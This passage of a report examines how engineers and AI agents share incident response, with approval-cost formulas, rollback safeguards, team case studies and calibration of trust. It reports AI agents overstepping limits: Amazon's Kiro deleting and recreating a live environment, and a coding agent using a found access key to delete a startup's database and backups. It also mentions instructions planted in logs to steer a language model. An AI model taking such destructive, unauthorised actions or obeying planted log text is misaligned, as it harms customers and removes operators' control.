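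An agent can also keep the list of affected services and customers, since this is mostly counting, but an engineer should check what the list leaves out. Zhao and colleagues want agents to record missing data explicitly, because otherwise the best-monitored parts of a system look the most suspicious. A region that sends no data can also be mistaken for a healthy one.

Engineers and agents should share control over which hypotheses stay open, because engineers fixate too, as Cloudflare's did on an attack that wasn't happening. Keeping an extra hypothesis open takes a few queries, while closing the right one can add hours to the investigation, so either side should be able to add one. The agent should close a hypothesis only when it can cite an observation that contradicts it, and the engineer should be able to reopen it.

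This requires a record of the ideas the agent abandoned. LeadDev's *Your AI agent just blamed the network team. Now what?* (2026), an article by an engineer who spent two years building such agents, advises companies not to deploy one that can't show its reasoning. Having several agents vote is a poor substitute, because agents that share a false assumption will agree.

How much evidence is enough depends on what someone is about to do with it. Let p be the probability that the diagnosis is right, B the benefit of acting if it is right, and H the harm of acting if it is wrong. Acting is better than doing nothing when

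p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H ÷ (B + H).

Suppose an outage costs $5,000 a minute and the right repair would end it 20 minutes sooner, so B is $100,000. If undoing a release by mistake costs $5,000, then undoing it is worthwhile at any probability above about 5%. If rebuilding a database by mistake costs $2 million, the probability has to exceed 95%. A diagnosis that is 75% likely to be right would be ample for undoing the release and far too weak for rebuilding the database. (In practice there is usually a third option, which is to run another query.)

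People should set B and H, because those figures reflect what the company is willing to risk. An agent can then do the arithmetic, but only if its probability is reliable, and a score like Atlassian's 0.87 comes with no assurance that it is. According to daily.dev, Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, told the QCon London conference that Claude, his own company's model, had mistaken a broken KV cache for a shortage of capacity. A KV cache stores a language model's intermediate results so that it doesn't have to compute them again. When it breaks, the servers have more work to do, so a capacity problem would have looked plausible, and extra servers might have hidden the fault. Palcuie also credited Claude with catching a fraud case that people would have missed. Until an agent has a track record on a company's own incidents, an engineer should judge whether its evidence justifies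 any action that is hard to undo.

### Naming a team and telling customers

Naming the responsible team can mean saying who should look at the problem now or who is at fault. Agents can reasonably decide who should look at it, because a team paged by mistake loses a few minutes and passes the incident on.

Deciding who is at fault is harder, although machine-gathered evidence can help. The LeadDev article describes a 3 a.m. call on which the cause, a change to a database's configuration, was obvious within 20 minutes. The group took another three hours to accept it, because the team with the most senior person on the call had directed attention to the network team and nobody wanted to challenge a director. An agent's findings would have been harder to dismiss. The article still leaves people to decide who is accountable, and recommends getting each team's agreement before an agent starts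 querying that team's systems.

Cook's objection to root causes is another reason for caution. In the payment incident, an agent could truthfully name either the payments team's unbounded cache or the checkout team's retries as the cause. If the company treats whichever one the agent lists first as a verdict, it blames one team even though the evidence doesn't settle which cause to name.

A company could automatically publish a notice that some payments are failing and that engineers are investigating, if the measurements behind it are sound. Publicly explaining the cause is riskier. Bluesky's status page blamed an outside provider for an outage that the provider had not caused. Even when a supplier is at fault, a company may not want to say so publicly. Michael Schade, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, recalls that the payments company Stripe had an early rule against publicly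 blaming a supplier, because Stripe had chosen the supplier and was therefore responsible for the results. An agent can follow such a rule, but people should decide whether to adopt it, because telemetry provides no basis for that choice.

### The case for letting the machine act

Asking a person for approval takes time, and some failures get worse by the minute. Retries, for example, can multiply the load on a failing database before an engineer starts investigating. Companies already accept simple automatic actions. Load balancers, which spread requests across servers, stop sending traffic to a dead server without waiting for approval.

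The number of incidents may also grow faster than the number of engineers. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) relates the number of incidents to the number of changes a company makes and the probability that each change causes a failure. If AI coding tools triple the number of changes and halve that probability, the company still has 50% more incidents.

The argument is even stronger at night. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a 2:33 a.m. alarm that an agent at Amazon diagnosed in under 14 minutes, leaving the on-call engineer to read the diagnosis and decide what to do. If the repair is routine, waiting for the engineer's decision may be the slowest part of the incident.

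Beth Adele Long takes the opposite view in Salter's Q&A. She favors read-only access during incidents because, she argues, any write access powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous. An agent could make a bizarre change at machine speed, and responders who were already confused would have to unwind it. Her argument is strong against general access, such as the ability to run any command. Load balancers and Narya are counterexamples for narrow access, since each is useful with only a very short list of actions.

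### When approval is worth the delay

Whether an engineer should review a proposed change comes down to a comparison. Review pays if

catch rate × error rate × harm > cost per minute × review time.

The error rate is the share of proposed changes that would do harm, and the catch rate is the share of those harmful changes that the reviewer stops. Suppose that an agent's error rate is 10%, each harmful change costs $500,000, the outage costs $5,000 a minute, and review takes four minutes, so the delay costs $20,000. A reviewer with a 60% catch rate prevents an average of $30,000 in harm per proposal (0.6 × 0.1 × $500,000), which is more than the delay costs. Review saves money only if the catch rate is above 40%, so it isn't worthwhile with a reviewer who catches 30% of the errors and prevents an average of $15,000 in harm.

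Changing one or two of these invented figures can reverse the answer.

| Situation | Average harm prevented | Cost of delay | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% catch rate, four minutes | $30,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| 30% catch rate, four minutes | $15,000 | $20,000 | No |
| 30% catch rate, two minutes thanks to a clear preview | $15,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Perfect reviewer who needs 15 minutes to wake up and log in | $50,000 | $75,000 | No |
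| 60% catch rate, but a mistake costs only $50,000 because it is easy to undo | $3,000 | $20,000 | No |
| 30% catch rate, but a mistake destroys data worth $5 million | $150,000 | $20,000 | Yes |

The best argument for automatic repair at night is that the engineer is asleep. Waiting for their review would do more harm than the errors it could prevent, however skilled they are. But the last row shows that even a poor reviewer is worth waiting for when a mistake can't be undone. Whether a person should approve an action therefore depends more on the harm it could do than on the time of day.

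The formula leaves out the cost of wrongly rejecting good proposals. If a reviewer with a 60% catch rate also rejects 5% of good repairs, and each rejection prolongs the outage by 20 minutes, those rejections cost an average of $4,500 per proposal (0.05 × 0.9 × $100,000), nearly half of the $10,000 advantage.

The error rate also differs from the rate of wrong diagnoses. An agent that blames the wrong service and restarts it may do no harm, and on SREGym some wrong diagnoses led to successful repairs. The catch rate is the hardest number to know. Reviewers miss more errors than they expect to, especially when a proposal is well written, so a company would do better to measure the catch rate in drills with planted errors than to assume it.

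People can also give their approval before the incident. The payments team might decide that an agent may restart any one of its servers when traffic is low, so that nobody has to wake up to confirm it. When L4 works well, people still make the decision, but they make it earlier and for a whole class of cases. They can do this only for cases they can foresee. LeadDev's article suggests that restarting a non-critical service at 3 a.m. may be safe to automate, but that changing firewall rules should always need a person's approval, however confident the agent is. It recommends that the team that runs the systems decide which actions need approval, and that the agent's developers leave this adjustable.

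### Previews, rollback and stop rules

Safeguards change the numbers in the formula. A preview shortens the review and makes errors easier to see, while a small trial and a working undo reduce the harm. For the payment incident, an agent with permission to undo a release might have to go through these steps, which follow the sequence that Zhao and colleagues recommend:

1. Check the preconditions. The previous version is still available, and the new one hasn't changed the format of the stored data in a way that the old one can't read.
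2. Work out which other services depend on the new version.
3. Show a preview listing the machines that will change, the version each will run and anything the agent would delete.
4. Get approval, from a person or from a policy that covers this exact action.
5. Change 5% of the machines and wait.
6. Check that latency on those machines is back under its target and that the backlog of unfinished payments is shrinking.
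7. Continue if the checks pass. If they fail, restore the previous state and hand over.

Step 6 is easy to skip because the platform will usually report that the command succeeded. Customers may still be unable to pay, since that report only confirms that the machines accepted the change.

Rollback also can't undo everything. Restoring an old version doesn't recall the emails that the new one sent or refund the cards it charged twice. And an undo works only if the agent can't destroy whatever the undo depends on. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), a community blog post, describes an April incident at a startup called PocketOS. A coding agent on a routine task found an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted both the database and its backups. Nine seconds is too short for anyone to intervene, so limits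 on the agent have to be in place before it starts.

Zhao and colleagues would therefore keep passwords and keys out of the model's reach. The agent sends each request to a separate program, which carries it out only if the rules allow it. This separation also matters because outsiders can often get text into a service's logs just by sending it requests, and that text may contain instructions aimed at a language model. An agent that reads such logs while holding a powerful key is a security risk even if its diagnoses are excellent.

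A stop rule sets the point at which the agent should give up. In an investigation, that might be when it reaches a time or query limit, finds conflicting evidence, or needs access it doesn't have. During a repair, a single failed check might be enough. The agent should then pass on what it found, what it still doesn't know and what it tried, so that the engineer doesn't have to start again. A kill switch lets a person halt all of the agent's changes at once. This helps when an agent keeps making small mistakes, but a fast deletion would finish before anyone could react.

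Zhao and colleagues also want authority to be easy to take away. If engineers begin to override an agent more often, or the telemetry it relies on changes, the agent should go back to investigating without write access until new tests justify restoring it. LeadDev suggests that agents start with even less authority. For at least 30 days, they would investigate real incidents while only the evaluation team sees the results.

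### The AWS disruption of December 2025

An outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows what can happen without these safeguards. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a February 2026 Financial Times report on the outage. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was disrupted for 13 hours. AWS reportedly gave such tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them. The engineers also made the changes without a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

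Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the disruption had affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. It argued that the same mistake could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. AWS told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorization by default.

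The newspaper's sources also said that another Amazon AI tool had been involved in a second outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Amazon's reply leaves much of the original account undisputed. The company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence but did not deny it. Its statement to Reuters, which The Standard carried, described the event as "brief" without giving a duration.

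Amazon described the problem as one of access control, not AI autonomy, but the two are hard to separate for an agent with write access. Kiro was set by default to ask first, but according to the newspaper it made a destructive change without the usual check. Under the definition that Zhao and colleagues use, its authority was therefore much higher than the default suggests. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same live environment, and people have certainly made worse mistakes, but an engineer might have hesitated first.

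Review would probably have been worth the time. The outage lasted 13 hours, or 780 minutes. Even if each minute of delay had done as much harm as a minute of the outage, a four-minute review that catches 30% of bad changes would be worthwhile if more than about 1.7% of such changes caused an outage this long (4 ÷ (0.3 × 780)). If the change wasn't urgent, the review would have taken little more than the reviewer's time. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, but according to The Stack, it did not define a "peer" or specify whether the rule covers access by an agent. Narrower permissions would also have helped, and they don't depend on anyone's attention.

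Withholding write access from an AI tool does not prevent its advice from contributing to an incident, as another Amazon case shows. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool, acting as a copilot, had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

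Amazon added that its systems had let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. Trying a change on a few machines first limits the damage whether a person or an agent makes the mistake. According to internal documents that Roytburg cites, an Amazon executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

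### The objection to leftovers

Stuart Rimell of Uptime Labs argues against letting the agent do whatever it does well and giving people the rest, an approach he calls the "Left-Over Principle" in a post that SRE Weekly's *Issue #516* quotes. He objects that each advance in automation leaves people with harder incidents that they are less prepared to handle. Uptime Labs sells incident training and benefits from that conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

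Suppose a team has 100 incidents a month. Ninety are routine and take 20 minutes each, and ten are hard and take three hours each, so each group takes 30 hours in total. If an agent takes over all the routine incidents, the team has 90% fewer incidents but only 50% less work. Engineers who used to see nine routine incidents for every hard one now see only an occasional hard one.

InfoQ lists two further drawbacks. Engineers join an incident after the agent has done much of the investigation, so they lack the context they would have gained by doing it themselves. They also remain responsible for decisions they may no longer have the expertise to make confidently. A person who approves repairs at 3 a.m. without understanding them delays the work, and their catch rate in the approval formula is close to zero.

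The alternative is to design the work for the engineer and the agent together. Parasuraman and his co-authors pointed out that automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing part of it, so the human side of the job needs designing too. Klein and colleagues' three requirements for teamwork are a reasonable guide. To be predictable, the agent would announce each change before making it, in the same channel everyone else uses. To maintain common ground, it would keep a short, current list of open hypotheses and the evidence for each, which engineers could read when they join the investigation. The third requirement is that the engineer can redirect the agent, for example by telling it to leave checkout alone and look at the memory graphs.

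Engineers and the agent would also check each other. When an engineer is about to restart the payment service, the agent could point out that nobody has saved a copy of the service's memory. In most approval schemes, only people do the checking, although engineers also make mistakes during incidents and a software check takes seconds.

In joint work, engineers spend time on incidents that the agent might have handled alone, which reduces the savings that justified buying it. Joint work would be a waste for a restart that has worked 500 times. It makes more sense when the harm is large or the fault is new, and those are the incidents an engineer most needs to have followed from the start. Research offers little help in deciding how much involvement is enough. Zhao and colleagues call for studies of how these systems affect expertise and accountability, and describe Nissist's user study as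 unusual. As a modest test, Long suggests that companies choosing a tool run a pilot and ask the engineers whether it made their work easier.

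## How do working teams divide the investigation?

Several large companies now run investigation agents on their own services and have described how engineers and agents divide the work. Somarouthu, who wrote about the 2:33 a.m. alarm, belongs to the Amazon team that runs the servers behind Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D’Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a test of a simpler assistant with another Amazon team, which runs a data-reporting service. *SuperDRI* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for database engineers at Microsoft. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for the systems that rank and recommend content at Meta. Google's AI Operator proposes repairs and carries out minor ones alone.

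All five teams assessed their own systems. Amazon sells Kiro, and Microsoft and Google sell AI tools and cloud services, so all three benefit from good results. Meta built Diviner for its own engineers.

| System | What starts it | What it may change | What engineers decide | How corrections return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro team's agent | A new ticket, usually from an alarm | Ticket comments and draft code, but not live systems | The next step, the severity, and when to close the ticket | Stored lessons, and playbooks that engineers review |
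| Amazon runbook assistant | A new ticket | Ticket comments | Everything else | Suggested runbook edits that engineers review |
| Microsoft's SuperDRI | An engineer's question | Nothing, since its queries are read-only | How to fix the problem | Engineers edit its map of past incidents |
| Meta's Diviner | An alert or an incident | Nothing | Whether and how to restore service | Owners approve updates after tests on old incidents |
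| Google's AI Operator | An alert | Minor repairs alone, critical ones after approval | Whether to approve critical repairs | Engineers confirm or correct the record of what fixed the incident |

### Thirteen minutes and 35 seconds

The Kiro team's alarm went off because answers from one AI model were stopping partway through. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and a dispatcher program started an agent session for it. The agent measured the failures, sorted them by type and tested competing explanations. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, it posted a diagnosis that linked every claim to the query behind it.

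The diagnosis left open whether the cause was a bug in the live software or a problem with how capacity was scaling. The agent also confirmed that the fault was affecting customers and recommended a next step. The engineer on call had to weigh the evidence and type one sentence, either to escalate the problem or to have the bug fixed. Somarouthu doesn't report which explanation proved correct, so the case is evidence of how quickly the agent can narrow a search, but not of its accuracy.

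In a representative month, the agent completed about 250 investigations unattended, with a median time of 13.6 minutes. The monthly bill was about the price of nine top-tier Kiro subscriptions.

About 96.9% of the triage agent's tool calls only read data. Each session gets temporary credentials that cover its declared task. They are read-only by default, and a request for administrator rights returns an error. In the AWS outage of December 2025, Kiro reportedly had the same permissions as the engineer running it. The triage agent also uses Kiro, but its permissions are narrower, so a similar mistake would do far less damage.

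The agent works from 107 playbooks, each covering one situation. It starts with only an index and opens a playbook when a ticket matches. Somarouthu found that giving the model every procedure at once stops working at about ten procedures, because instructions for alarms that haven't gone off fill up its context.

The strongest available model leads each investigation, and cheaper models run searches in parallel. When a judgment is ambiguous, the system asks models from three providers and collects more evidence if their answers differ.

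The team has not found one level of independence that suits all the agent's work. In one week, engineers told the agent to stop asking permission to draft code changes, since a person reviews every draft. They also told it never to close a ticket or change its severity. Because the agent can't even raise the severity, an underrated incident stays underrated until somebody reads the ticket.

The agent's early comments were accurate but far too long, and it posted them where customers could see them. It now writes a short comment there and puts the details in a separate work log. According to Somarouthu, other teams judge the agent by its worst comment.

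### Starting early, or waiting for a question

Meta starts some investigations before there is an incident. Its engineers created extra alerts, meant only for the agent, that go off before symptoms are severe enough to page a person. In matched incidents, Ghosh and colleagues found that these early investigations delivered their results first in 95% of cases, with a median lead of about half an hour.

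Early alerts are more often false, but a false one uses some computing time instead of waking anyone. It also adds load to the monitoring systems, so Meta limits how many queries the agent can run. The half-hour lead is based on when the results were available, but engineers may not have read them any sooner.

Giving the agent a head start helps because an engineer can sometimes investigate faster. When a familiar fault returns, an experienced engineer may already know where to look, while the agent still has to choose tools, wait for data and retry failed calls. Diviner takes a median of seven minutes to produce its first useful hypothesis and about 15 to reach a conclusion.

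Microsoft's engineers start the agent themselves and then talk to it. *GraphMind* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper by the same team, covers 12 weeks of use across four database services. The typical conversation with the team's own version had four rounds, and the agent took about eight seconds to answer in each. An engineer who works this way sees the evidence as it arrives and can redirect the search, which is one of Klein and colleagues' three requirements for teamwork. The Kiro team's engineers can sleep 13 minutes longer, but they have to work through the agent's finished argument when they wake up.

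### What Claude noticed, and what it misread

Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, explained in his March 2026 QCon London talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, that he now consults Claude before checking his dashboards. When an alert pages him, he gives Claude the query behind it and asks it to look for anything he would not normally check. The first results are ready when he reaches his computer five or ten minutes later.

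The fraud case that he credits to Claude began on New Year's Eve with a rise in server errors. Claude found that an image-processing program was failing, then read some of the failed requests and saw that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending them. Claude checked when those accounts were created and found about 4,000 from the same period with the same pattern of email address. The other 3,800 had never sent a request. Claude concluded that this was fraud and that the errors were a distraction.

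Palcuie says he would have stopped at the errors, reported a bug to the team that owned the program, and not called the fraud team. Each query was simple. Claude's advantage was that it kept asking follow-up questions, with almost no effort, after a person would have had a good enough answer.

In his example of failure, Claude mistook a broken KV cache for a shortage of capacity. The broken cache caused errors and also made the system process old prompts again, which roughly doubled the number of processing requests. Claude saw the requests rise on the graph just as the errors appeared and concluded that traffic had risen.

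A check from the payment example would distinguish between the two explanations. If customers are sending no more prompts than usual but the servers are processing twice as many, the extra work is coming from inside the system. Palcuie says he has corrected Claude on this six or seven times. He could add a note about the cache to its standing instructions, but he expects Claude would still confuse correlation with cause in other situations. He warns that a new colleague would be persuaded by Claude's explanation immediately.

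The Kiro team's agent avoided a similar mistake. An alarm on a new model seemed to indicate a general capacity shortage. The agent matched each error to the record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the isolated groups of servers that handle requests. This pointed to uneven quotas between the groups and exposed a bug in a service that Kiro depends on. Somarouthu reports that no newer model has helped as much as the rule that the agent must test and rule out rival hypotheses before it states a conclusion.

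The rule may explain the different results, but the choice of stories may too. Somarouthu wrote on the website of the product the agent runs on. Palcuie's employer sells the model he discussed, so his criticism is more persuasive than his praise. He described models from early 2026, and newer ones may not misread that graph.

Palcuie doesn't think anyone can yet trust language models to handle incidents, but he still acts on some of Claude's weaker suggestions. If Claude lists a recent release as one of three possible causes, and the release is easy to undo, he recommends undoing it and checking whether the errors fall.

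He also uses Claude to follow one request through several systems, list what changed just before an incident, and draft reports afterwards. The drafts are readable, but Claude settles too quickly on one root cause and lacks background, such as why nobody tested the backup database. He therefore tells Claude to leave a marked gap wherever it is unsure, and the report isn't official until a person has filled the gaps. The easiest success has been shift handovers, where Claude condenses up to 400 messages into a paragraph with links. This works only if the engineer on duty has recorded their thinking in the shared channel.

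### Read-only agents and their exceptions

Most of these teams deny the investigating model write access, but in different ways. Before an investigation starts, Meta removes every tool known to make changes. Each underlying service then checks permissions again, in case a tool that looks read-only can make changes.

Microsoft's agent runs its queries under the permissions of the engineer who asked, so it can't see anything that the engineer can't. This is a drawback when the cause is in another team's system, as it may be. Zhu and colleagues examined the poorest results in the GraphMind study and found that about 20% of the failures involved restricted systems or another team's data.

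Google's AI Operator can make changes, but only through a separate safety program. That program does a trial run without making the change, confirms that the target has an open incident, and checks for other changes in progress. If the risk looks unusually high, the program withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and sends the request to an engineer. As Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain, engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent's changes at once.

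Cloud providers now sell agents of this kind. AWS DevOps Agent investigates an incident and writes a plan for fixing it. AWS advertises that customers in the trial period reported resolving incidents up to 75% faster, which is the best result rather than a typical one. Another AWS feature, CloudWatch investigations, can suggest an automated runbook. The customer reviews the runbook and starts it, as indicated by the title of AWS's instructions, *Reviewing and executing suggested runbook remediations for CloudWatch investigations*.

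A commercial agent's permissions depend heavily on how the customer sets it up. A Japanese guide to AWS DevOps Agent, Sato's *AWS DevOps Agentの全体構造と設定箇所を図解してみた* (2026), shows that customers choose which outside services to connect, which resources the agent may investigate, and three roles that govern its access. The agent can also connect to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Buyers have to check the roles, since the words "investigates incidents" in a product description don't limit what the agent can do.

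Customers can also use an agent that only investigates as part of a system that makes changes automatically. The cosmetics company Mary Kay put AWS DevOps Agent inside a larger system that compares the company's network settings with a stored description of the correct ones. If the two differ at 2 a.m., the system can write a correction and merge it into the official code without waking anyone. AWS says this takes under two minutes and costs about $1 per resolved action.

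LaunchDarkly, which sells software for controlling releases, stops one step earlier, at a proposed code change. One of its agents investigates the alert, another reviews the plan for a fix, and the on-call engineer is tagged to look at the proposed change. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the company's automated code builds and tests fail. The setup kit Anthropic offers other teams for a similar job is more cautious than LaunchDarkly's system, because its version of the agent is read-only.

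NeuBird, a startup, wants to reverse the usual roles. Stevens (2026) reports in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* that its new product makes the agent the incident commander, which calls in people when an incident requires their judgment. NeuBird's president says the product can roll out a security patch within milliseconds or seconds, subject to the customer's approvals. A person can't approve each patch that quickly, so the approval has to be a policy written beforehand.

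### How corrections come back

When an engineer corrects the Kiro team's agent, the system stores the correction and includes it in every later session. Engineers also look for whatever misled the agent, which is often a document. One outdated line in a reference page ended up in several tickets before anyone noticed. Correcting the page takes about five minutes and helps human readers too.

After an unfamiliar incident, the agent drafts a new playbook or a change to an old one, and engineers review the draft. The software that stored corrections had weaker checks. When a session was interrupted, it saved any pending text, including raw ticket comments, and the agent treated those comments as established lessons in later sessions. The team now checks the format of each lesson before storing it and removes bad ones every night. The format check catches stray comments but not false lessons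 that are correctly formatted.

D'Antonio and Xie warn about the same kind of loop. They advise against letting an agent read its own past feedback, because it can then treat a wrong answer as evidence and repeat it.

Microsoft's software builds a graph of past experience from more than 1,300 old incidents. The graph has over 10,000 entries, mostly problems and actions. Links between entries show that one problem causes another, an action resolves a problem, or one action usually follows another. From the payment incident, the software might record that "memory full" causes "slow payments", that "compare memory between versions" leads to "check the latest release", and that "undo the release" resolves "memory full". If another service runs out of memory a month later, the agent can search for similar problems and find those checks.

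Engineers can edit the graph, and the next investigation uses the change. This lets them add checks that everyone on the team knows but nobody has written in a ticket. They can also inspect the agent's knowledge in the graph, and some of Microsoft's teams have asked for direct access so they can use it for training.

The software can also adjust the graph, using a method modeled on how ants follow trails marked by other ants. When an investigation scores well, the links it used gain weight, so later searches are more likely to follow them. In a test on 163 incidents, the share of conclusions unsupported by the evidence fell from 10.5% to 7.8%, but the margins of error overlap, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Part of the score comes from a language model, and an engineer's rating takes priority only when there is one. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method could also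 come to favor common faults too strongly.

Meta has the strictest process. Its software sorts repeated failures into groups and proposes a change to the agent's instructions or tools. It then reruns old incidents with and without the change, using only evidence available at the time of the alert. If the new version does better and causes no harm elsewhere, the engineer who owns the instructions decides whether to adopt it. After more than 100 rounds, the process had proposed about 30 new skills, and owners had accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them. The usefulness of Diviner's answers rose by about 5%, but Ghosh and colleagues don't claim the updates caused the rise.

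### What the teams measured

In the Amazon runbook study, eight engineers took turns on call for 17 weeks, during which 232 tickets arrived. Throughout the study, an agent searched the runbook, looked at logs and commented on each new ticket, usually within 36 seconds and at a cost of about one cent. In the second phase, another agent read each ticket after it closed, compared the first agent's comment with what had fixed the problem, and suggested changes to the runbook.

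D’Antonio and Xie conclude that engineers resolved incidents faster, and they point to a fall in the weekly averages after the third week. Adding up their weekly figures gives a different picture:

| | Phase 1 (8 weeks) | Phase 2 (9 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Average time an alarm ticket stayed open | 4.2 days | 4.7 days |
| Average time a customer ticket stayed open | 7.8 days | 9.6 days |
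| Runbook changes | 28 | 21 |
| Runbook changes per ticket | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Tickets stayed open slightly longer in the second phase, and engineers changed the runbook less often after the agent began suggesting changes. This doesn't prove that the suggestions backfired. Twice as many tickets arrived in the second phase, which left engineers less time to update the runbook, and they may already have filled its obvious gaps. The study had no comparison group or measurements from before the agent was introduced. Tickets can also stay open for days after service returns, so D'Antonio and Xie wish they had measured time to diagnosis instead.

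The engineers liked the assistant and wanted to keep it. They also caught its mistakes, such as a suggestion to check a log file that didn't exist. When a faulty internal library caused a failure that the runbook didn't cover, the assistant offered only loosely related advice. The engineer on call worked out the cause and wrote the missing runbook page.

Meta reports a much larger benefit. Among teams that had written their own instructions for Diviner, the time from detecting an incident to restoring service was about 52% lower when engineers used the agent. Among teams that hadn't, it was at most 10% lower. The instructions may well explain the difference, since agents often fail because they don't know a company's systems. But teams that write instructions may also be better run or have easier incidents, and Ghosh and colleagues caution that the comparison can't separate these explanations.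 Engineers' estimated work before restoring service fell by only 15%.

Google ran the best-designed evaluation and found the smallest improvement. In its A/B test, some incidents got the system that gives engineers one likely cause and the steps to verify it, and others didn't. The system cut the average time to restore service by 10%. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also credit AI-built dashboards with a reduction of about 44% for the incidents they support, but don't say whether that came from an A/B test. They give no sample size for either result. Until other companies run similar tests, 10% seems a more sensible expectation for advice alone than 44% or 52%.

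Accuracy figures are scarcer. Somarouthu gives none for the 250 monthly investigations. Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of the cases that Meta could score, and gave a useful direction in 60%. It did best on infrastructure and network faults (55% exact) and poorly on memory leaks and exhausted resources (30%), the group that includes the payment incident. Meta says this is because diagnosing memory faults requires detailed records of how each program used its resources over time, which the agent often can't get.

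Microsoft's results depend on the definition of success. Zhu and colleagues report that SuperDRI "reaches mitigation" in more than 90% of 61 past incidents. In the GraphMind paper, the similar term "mitigation reach" means only that the agent finished with a conclusive answer, whether or not it was right. Experts scored 62 conversations from real use and judged that the agent found a definite root cause in 26%, provided useful evidence in 71%, and gave nothing useful in 3%. The paper's headline figure is that 97% of conversations produced something an engineer could act on, but the average usefulness score was 3.1 out of 5.

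Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026) describes an incident in which the company's monitoring assistant found the cause in eight minutes and its engineers took 28. The cause was a database query that had used up all the available connections. An AI tool had written the query, which had passed automated tests and human review. The engineers were also undoing releases and restarting machines during those 28 minutes, while the assistant only had to investigate. Grafana sells the assistant and chose which incident to write about, so the story is evidence that an agent can find a cause faster than engineers, but not of how often it does.

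## How can an engineer judge how far to trust machine-gathered evidence?

Meta's Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of the cases its developers could score. An engineer can't tell from that average whether a particular diagnosis is right, so during an incident they have to judge it from the evidence that comes with it, usually within minutes.

### Calibrated trust

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people rely on machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is behavior. For example, an operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to set it up.

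Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust, which is trusting the machine beyond its abilities, leads to misuse, including automation bias (following the machine's wrong advice or missing what it failed to flag). Distrust, which is trusting it less than its abilities justify, leads to disuse. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

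Trust that matches a machine's average accuracy can still be of little use for judging a particular diagnosis. Diviner correctly diagnosed 55% of infrastructure and network faults but only 30% of memory leaks and exhausted resources. An engineer who gives every Diviner diagnosis even odds is about right overall, but too skeptical about network faults and too trusting about memory leaks. Lee and See call trust functionally specific when it varies with the function the machine is performing, and temporally specific when it also changes with the situation, for example when an outage has stopped half the logs from arriving.

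### Three questions about one diagnosis

Suppose an agent reports that the payment service's memory has climbed since the latest release, concludes that the release is leaking memory, and recommends a restart. The engineer has three questions to answer:

- Is the observation real? The graph might show a different service, or yesterday.
- Does it support the hypothesis? Memory might climb every afternoon as traffic grows.
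- Is the proposed fix right? A restart would only hide the leak for a while.

Each answer depends on the one before, so uncertainty compounds. In an invented example, the observation has a 95% chance of being real, the hypothesis has an 80% chance of being right if the observation is real, and the fix has a 70% chance of being right if the hypothesis is right. The chance that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 53%. An engineer who confirms that the graph is accurate and then restarts the servers has checked the observation, but not the hypothesis or the fix.

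*Causely* (2026), a benchmark from a company that sells root-cause analysis software, includes a clear example of an agent failing on the second question. The testers asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex for the root cause of an incident that did not exist. Codex found refused connections in the checkout service's logs and blamed a restart of the product catalog 74 minutes earlier. The errors and the restart were both real, but neither was evidence of a current fault.

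### What "90% sure" should mean

Many tools attach a confidence score to each diagnosis, and statisticians use "calibration" for a property of such scores. Scores are calibrated if, for every value p,

P(the diagnosis is right | the stated confidence is p) = p.

Suppose an agent marks 100 diagnoses "90% sure" and 70 are right. If its scores were calibrated, about 90 would have been right, so the agent is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large over 100 cases. It might explain the same gap over ten cases, since a calibrated agent would still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

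An overconfident score causes harm when someone acts on it. If a wrong repair does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the repair is worth trying only when the diagnosis has more than an 80% chance of being right. An engineer who believes the 90% score will go ahead, but at the true rate of 70%, the repair does more harm than good on average.

The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the diagnoses into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

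ECE = Σ (nₘ ÷ n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of diagnoses in group m and n is the total. Adding two more invented groups to the example gives this:

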